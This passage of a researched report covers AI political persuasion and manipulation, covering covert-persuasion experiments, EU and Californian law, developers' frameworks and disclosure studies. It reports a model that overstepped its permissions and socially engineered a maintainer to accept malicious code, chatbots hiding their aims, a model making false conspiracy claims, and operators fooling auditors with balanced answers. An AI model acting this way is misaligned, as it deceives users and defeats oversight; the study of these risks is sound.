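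The field experiment supports Simon and Tadepalli on the method it tested, but Velez and colleagues list several reasons why a determined company might achieve more. They studied one issue with a deliberately restrained prompt. They didn't train the model to persuade, and people had used it for only about four weeks before the hidden arguments began. A company could also have its chatbot draw on biased sources. But the payments, the suggested topics and the choice of an issue on which few people have firm views made persuasion easier than usual. The researchers expect smaller effects on a polarised issue or in a prominent election.

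They also caution that even a small effect could matter in a close election. If 30% of voters used the same chatbot and its hidden arguments persuaded one in a hundred of them, the vote would move by 0.3 percentage points, enough to turn a 49.8% share into 50.1%. This assumes the one-point estimate is correct, although the experiment can't rule out an effect of zero. A company could try to increase the effect by having the chatbot raise politics more often or argue harder, but users and outside researchers would then be more likely to notice.

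In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, written for the research organisation Forethought, Linch (2026) places today's AI somewhere between an average person and an average professional persuader, giving more weight to the lack of visible effects than to the experiments. But Linch argues that experiments may understate what the models can do. In an OpenAI test, raters placed GPT-4o's arguments at about the 78th percentile of human replies on r/ChangeMyView, while the undisclosed accounts that the Zurich researchers ran on the forum reached the 98th. Those accounts could invent identities and choose the best of 16 drafts, which a company or campaign acting in bad faith could also do. The two percentiles aren't directly comparable, because the first comes from raters and the second from the forum's users.

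Much of this dispute concerns mass opinion, where a persuader needs to reach many people, but some uses of persuasion require reaching only one. AISI's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) describes a model that, while trying to solve a cybersecurity challenge in the institute's own testing, went beyond what it was allowed to do and used social engineering to try to get the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code. AISI cautions that examples like this don't show how effective such influence is. We can't infer much about this kind of risk from the low rate of political conversations, because a maintainer has to read messages from strangers as part of the job.

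## Laws, company policies and tested safeguards

The European Union bans manipulative AI only where the manipulation causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. A company that secretly instructed its chatbot to argue about universal basic income, as Velez and colleagues did, would probably not break this ban. Other rules require chatbots to identify themselves as machines, but in experiments this disclosure has made almost no difference to their persuasiveness.

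### The EU ban, element by element

The ban, Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act, has applied since 2 February 2025, according to *Prohibited practices* by Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur. A July 2026 law amended the Act to add bans on sexual deepfakes and child sexual abuse material (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026). Those bans took effect on 2 December 2026 (Abreu Advogados, *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI*, 2026), and neither concerns persuasion.

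In its 2025 guidelines, which are not binding, the European Commission divides Article 5(1)(a) into four conditions. All of them must hold:

1. Someone puts an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The techniques aim to distort people's behaviour materially, or have that effect. They must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, and so lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made.
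4. The distorted behaviour causes someone significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

Subliminal techniques, such as flashing an image too quickly to notice, work outside awareness. Manipulative techniques undermine free choice, typically by exploiting biases or vulnerabilities. A technique can be manipulative even if the person notices it but can't resist it, which makes this definition closer to Blumenthal-Barby's account of manipulation than to those that require secrecy. Deceptive techniques present false or misleading information with the aim or effect of deceiving people.

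The Commission doesn't read the word "purposefully" as requiring human intent. The ban can cover a system that learns to manipulate or deceive because doing so improves its performance, even if no human wanted that result. The reward model that made chatbots more persuasive and less accurate in the 2025 political experiments shows how this might happen. The Commission is more lenient about incidental errors, especially if the provider has warned users and built in safeguards. It is less likely to be lenient about systems for health, education or elections, such as a campaign's chatbot.

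The harm can be physical, psychological, financial or economic. Its severity, scale and duration matter, as does the vulnerability of the people affected. A changed political opinion doesn't fit easily into any of these types, although the Commission says wider harm to society can compound these harms.

Fines can reach €35 million or, for companies, 7% of worldwide annual turnover if that is higher. The Commission says authorities should interpret the ban narrowly because the penalties are so large. The ban applies even to free and open-source systems, which are exempt from much of the Act.

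### Between lawful persuasion and prohibited manipulation

The Commission describes persuasion as open about the system's objectives, accurate, and respectful of people's ability to judge for themselves. Persuasion may appeal to emotions as well as reason. Manipulation is mostly covert, and often benefits the manipulator in a way that harms the other person.

The chatbots in the 2025 political experiments had instructions not to reveal their goal, so they don't fit this description of persuasion. But that alone wouldn't make them illegal, because many manipulative systems fall short of the harm threshold. The Commission gives the example of a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people quit smoking. In El-Sayed and colleagues' terms, the ban doesn't apply to process harm without a serious harmful outcome.

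The same reasoning applies to companion apps. A clingy reply that delays a goodbye by a minute or so is probably legal, but the Commission's examples of significant harm include emotional dependence on an app that brings a risk of suicidal behaviour.

Consumer law covers some of the cases in between because it prohibits misleading and aggressive commercial practices even when they cause no significant harm. The EU's Court of Justice has held that even accurate information can mislead consumers, so carefully selected facts could be unlawful in a sales conversation. The chatbot that secretly promoted sponsored e-books in Salvi and colleagues' experiment would be more likely to violate consumer law than the AI Act's ban.

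### Disclosure in Europe and California

According to the law firm Pearl Cohen, Article 50 of the AI Act has required chatbot providers since 2 August 2026 to make sure people know they are talking to an AI, unless this is obvious from the context. In *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026), the Commission approved guidelines on this duty but postponed their formal adoption until translations were ready. By 5 November it had published the translations with its *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026).

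Article 50 requires disclosure that a chatbot is an AI, but not disclosure of its purpose. EU political advertising rules go further by requiring advertisements to name their sponsors, but *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* points out that those rules don't govern chatbots.

California's bot law, *Business and Professions Code section 17941*, prohibits using a bot to mislead someone in California about its artificial identity, but only if the purpose is to deceive them about the content of the conversation in order to encourage a sale or influence a vote. Anyone who clearly discloses that the bot is a bot is not liable under that section. A bill to amend the law, *CA AB410*, stalled in committee in August 2025.

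California's newer laws focus on companion chatbots and children. O'Melveny's *California Continues its Push to Regulate AI* (2025) describes a law requiring companies to tell users of companion chatbots that they are interacting with an AI. Another bill would originally have banned "emotionally manipulative" chatbots for children, according to Axios' *California's next AI chatbots fight* (2025), but the governor vetoed even a narrower version. Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* that he signed further child-protection laws in September 2026, including limits on chatbot sessions.

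### Risks that developers assess

The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) defines harmful manipulation in its safety chapter as the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour, aimed at large populations or at people who make high-stakes decisions. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists it as one of four risks that providers must always assess, along with cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. If a risk is unacceptable, the provider has to reduce it and assess it again.

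The code is voluntary, and this chapter concerns only the most advanced models, according to a statement by its chairs on artificialintelligenceact.eu. Providers that don't sign must meet the Act's obligations in another way.

Developers have moved in different directions in their own risk frameworks. OpenAI's 2023 Preparedness Framework rated persuasion on four levels, and a model reached "high" if it could persuade as effectively as a top national political campaign. In April 2025 OpenAI dropped persuasion from the risks tracked in the framework. It said it would handle the risk through its rules for model behaviour, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. OpenAI still has to assess harmful manipulation because it signed the EU code.

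Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation as a risk in its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. The threshold for this risk covers models that people could misuse to substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, causing severe harm on a large scale.

These two thresholds require different evidence. OpenAI's old threshold was about persuasiveness, so AI's lead over champion debaters is relevant to it. Google DeepMind's threshold also depends on how much harm would follow, which experiments with small bonuses and invented charities can't show.

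### Rules for how models behave

OpenAI and Anthropic also publish documents that describe how their models should behave. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution allows Claude to appeal to emotions or self-interest when the appeal is accurate and relevant, but not to exploit psychological weaknesses or biases. A true story about a sick child could be acceptable under this rule, but blaming Tom for a child's death would not be. OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec permits general political persuasion but not content that manipulates the political views of a particular person or group by exploiting their characteristics.

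OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's guidelines for Claude are both against hidden agendas. The Model Spec prohibits the assistant from steering users towards an agenda of its own, including by emphasising facts selectively or concealing relevant ones. Anthropic's test is whether Claude would be comfortable telling people how it is influencing them.

An agenda can also come from the business that deploys the model. The ban on the assistant having "its own" agenda doesn't obviously cover that case, although the Model Spec's honesty rules still apply. Anthropic addresses it more directly. It allows businesses to restrict what Claude does but forbids them from using it to manipulate users against their own interests, for instance through false urgency or threats.

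Neither document guarantees how a model will behave. Claude Opus 4.6 made many false claims in support of conspiracy theories after Costello and colleagues gave it permission.

### A fundraising bot that invents a daughter

Suppose the charity that runs the children's clinics replaces its nurse with a chatbot. The bot tells Ruth a made-up story about its daughter nearly dying of pneumonia before one of the clinics treated her, and asks for €10.

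| Rule | Does the bot break it? |
| --- | --- |
| EU ban on harmful manipulation | Almost certainly not, because losing €10 isn't significant harm |
| EU disclosure duty | Only if Ruth isn't told that she is talking to an AI and it isn't obvious |
| EU consumer law | Possibly, if asking for a donation counts as a commercial practice |
| California's bot law | No, because it covers sales and votes but not donations |
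| EU code and developers' risk frameworks | No, because they concern far larger harms |
| Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec | Yes, because the bot presents a false story as true |

The story is clearly deceptive. If the charity's prompt asked for personal experiences, the charity could hardly call the falsehood incidental, since a chatbot has none. The story may also have changed Ruth's decision. But the case against the charity fails because a €10 donation is too small a harm. A larger campaign might not change that, even if a million such donations raised €10 million, because the Commission requires the effect on each individual to be significant.

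The answer could change if the bot persuaded someone deep in debt to give €300 a month. That might cause significant financial harm, and it could also fall under Article 5(1)(b), a related ban on exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic situation.

Disclosure wouldn't solve the problem either, because the bot could say that it is an AI and then tell Ruth about an invented girl called Maria. That would satisfy Article 50, but Ruth would be just as misinformed. In California, a bot that disclosed it was an AI could use the same story to sell charity T-shirts without liability under the bot law, though fraud laws might apply.

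### Labels, lessons and warnings

Five experiments have tested the effect of telling people something about the AI before it tries to persuade them. The table compares each message with no message. Entries are points on a 100-point scale unless marked as percentages.

| What people saw | Participants | Change in persuasion (95% interval) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A label saying an AI wrote the text | 1,601 Americans | +0.1 points (−1.7 to 2.0) |
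| A label saying the chatbot is an AI | 1,500 UK adults, in three groups | +0.1 points (90% interval −2.0 to 2.1) |
| That label, plus the chatbot's aim and instructions | The same 1,500 | −6.8 points (−9.2 to −4.4) |
| A short AI-literacy lesson, before a chat about housing | 1,992 Americans | −1.8 points (−2.9 to −0.7) |
| The same lesson, before a chat on one of 15 political topics | 1,216 Americans, in three groups | −3.2 points (−6.5 to 0.04) |
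| A strong warning that the chatbot is biased against their party | 2,144 Americans, in four groups | −28% (−40% to −16%) |

*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which everyone read a message by GPT-4o about one of four policies, such as paying college athletes. Support rose by an average of 9.7 points, and labelling the message as AI-generated did not reduce the effect. The label credited the message to an "expert AI model", which may have reassured people as well as warned them. Rogiers and colleagues describe an experiment in which people judged AI-labelled arguments less persuasive than identical ones with a human label, but people can rate an argument as weak and still be swayed by it.

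Labels on chatbots may fail because they tell people little they don't already know. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, 98% to 99% of participants knew they had talked to an AI, whether or not they saw a label. Nearly 30% of those who saw no label remembered seeing one. By contrast, many people didn't believe Jessie's "(bot)" label.

Telling people what the chatbot was trying to do worked much better. When a card quoted the chatbot's actual instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to conceal its goal, opinions moved by 6.3 points, compared with 13.1 with the AI label alone. People also argued back more. The chatbot was designed to be equally persuasive whichever card people saw, because the server didn't know which one they had seen. The experiment can't show which part of the card mattered. A card that gave only the chatbot's aim might have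 a smaller effect, since learning that a chatbot has been told to hide its aim would make most people suspicious.

*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) tested a more general message. Just before the conversation, people read that LLMs can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, and that someone can prompt them to persuade or manipulate. They then talked with either GPT-4.1, which argued about housing, or Grok 4.5, which argued about one of 15 political topics. In the second experiment, some people were also told which side the model would take, but this added almost nothing to the message's effect.

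Orchinik and Rand's main estimate is that the warnings reduced persuasion by 48.1% (95% interval 36.8% to 59.5%). The combined reduction was 2.06 points, about a quarter of the average 8.42-point shift without a warning. The two calculations weight the results differently. The percentage probably depends mostly on the housing experiment, which had about 500 people per combination of warning and strategy, while the other had about 27 per combination of warning and topic. The models also argued against most people's starting opinions, so some of the 8.42 points may be extreme answers moving back towards the middle, which would make the true percentage reduction higher. The evidence that the warnings helped is stronger than the evidence that they halved persuasion.

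### The cost of making people suspicious

A warning can also protect false beliefs. DiGiuseppe and Robison told their chatbot to stay truthful while it argued against economic misconceptions. Without a warning, 34.4% of people abandoned the misconception completely, compared with 22.1% after the strongest warning about political bias. A political party could use such warnings to keep its supporters from listening to accurate corrections.

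The warning also slightly reduced general trust in AI chatbots and people's willingness to use AI to challenge their opinions. Orchinik and Rand's lesson had no significant effect on trust in generative AI. But they tested it on contested political questions with reasonable arguments on both sides, so they couldn't show whether it helps people reject bad arguments while still accepting good ones. A useful test would give the same lesson before accurate and misleading conversations and compare how much it reduces persuasion in each. None of these experiments shows whether a warning still works after someone has seen it many times.

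### What a determined operator could leave out

The most effective disclosure depends on the operator's honesty. A scammer could leave out the AI label, lie about the chatbot's aim, omit any instruction to be accurate and choose a model that doesn't refuse. A propagandist could use a small, freely available model and ignore the EU code. Legal penalties may deter an identifiable company, but they do little to deter people who operate anonymous accounts.

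A literacy lesson is harder to remove because it can come from a school, a newspaper or another company. The AI Act requires companies to support AI literacy among the staff and others who operate their AI systems, but not among the people who talk to their chatbots.

Outside audits don't need the operator's permission. *AI Watchdog* (2026) proposes a separate agent that flags manipulative patterns in a user's conversations with an AI. Like audits of chatbots' replies, such a tool depends on its list of patterns and could miss manipulation that relies on carefully selected facts.

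Rare persuasion is also hard to detect. In the field experiment, UBI came up in about 3.4% of conversations with the chatbot that had the hidden instruction. An auditor who sampled 20 of those conversations at random would have about a 50% chance of seeing no mention of it, and one who sampled 100 would have about a 3% chance. Even if the auditor found a mention, one sentence about UBI in an answer about wages would look unremarkable. To detect the slant, the auditor would have to compare many answers on the same topic, and the operator could try to recognise the auditor's accounts and give them balanced answers.
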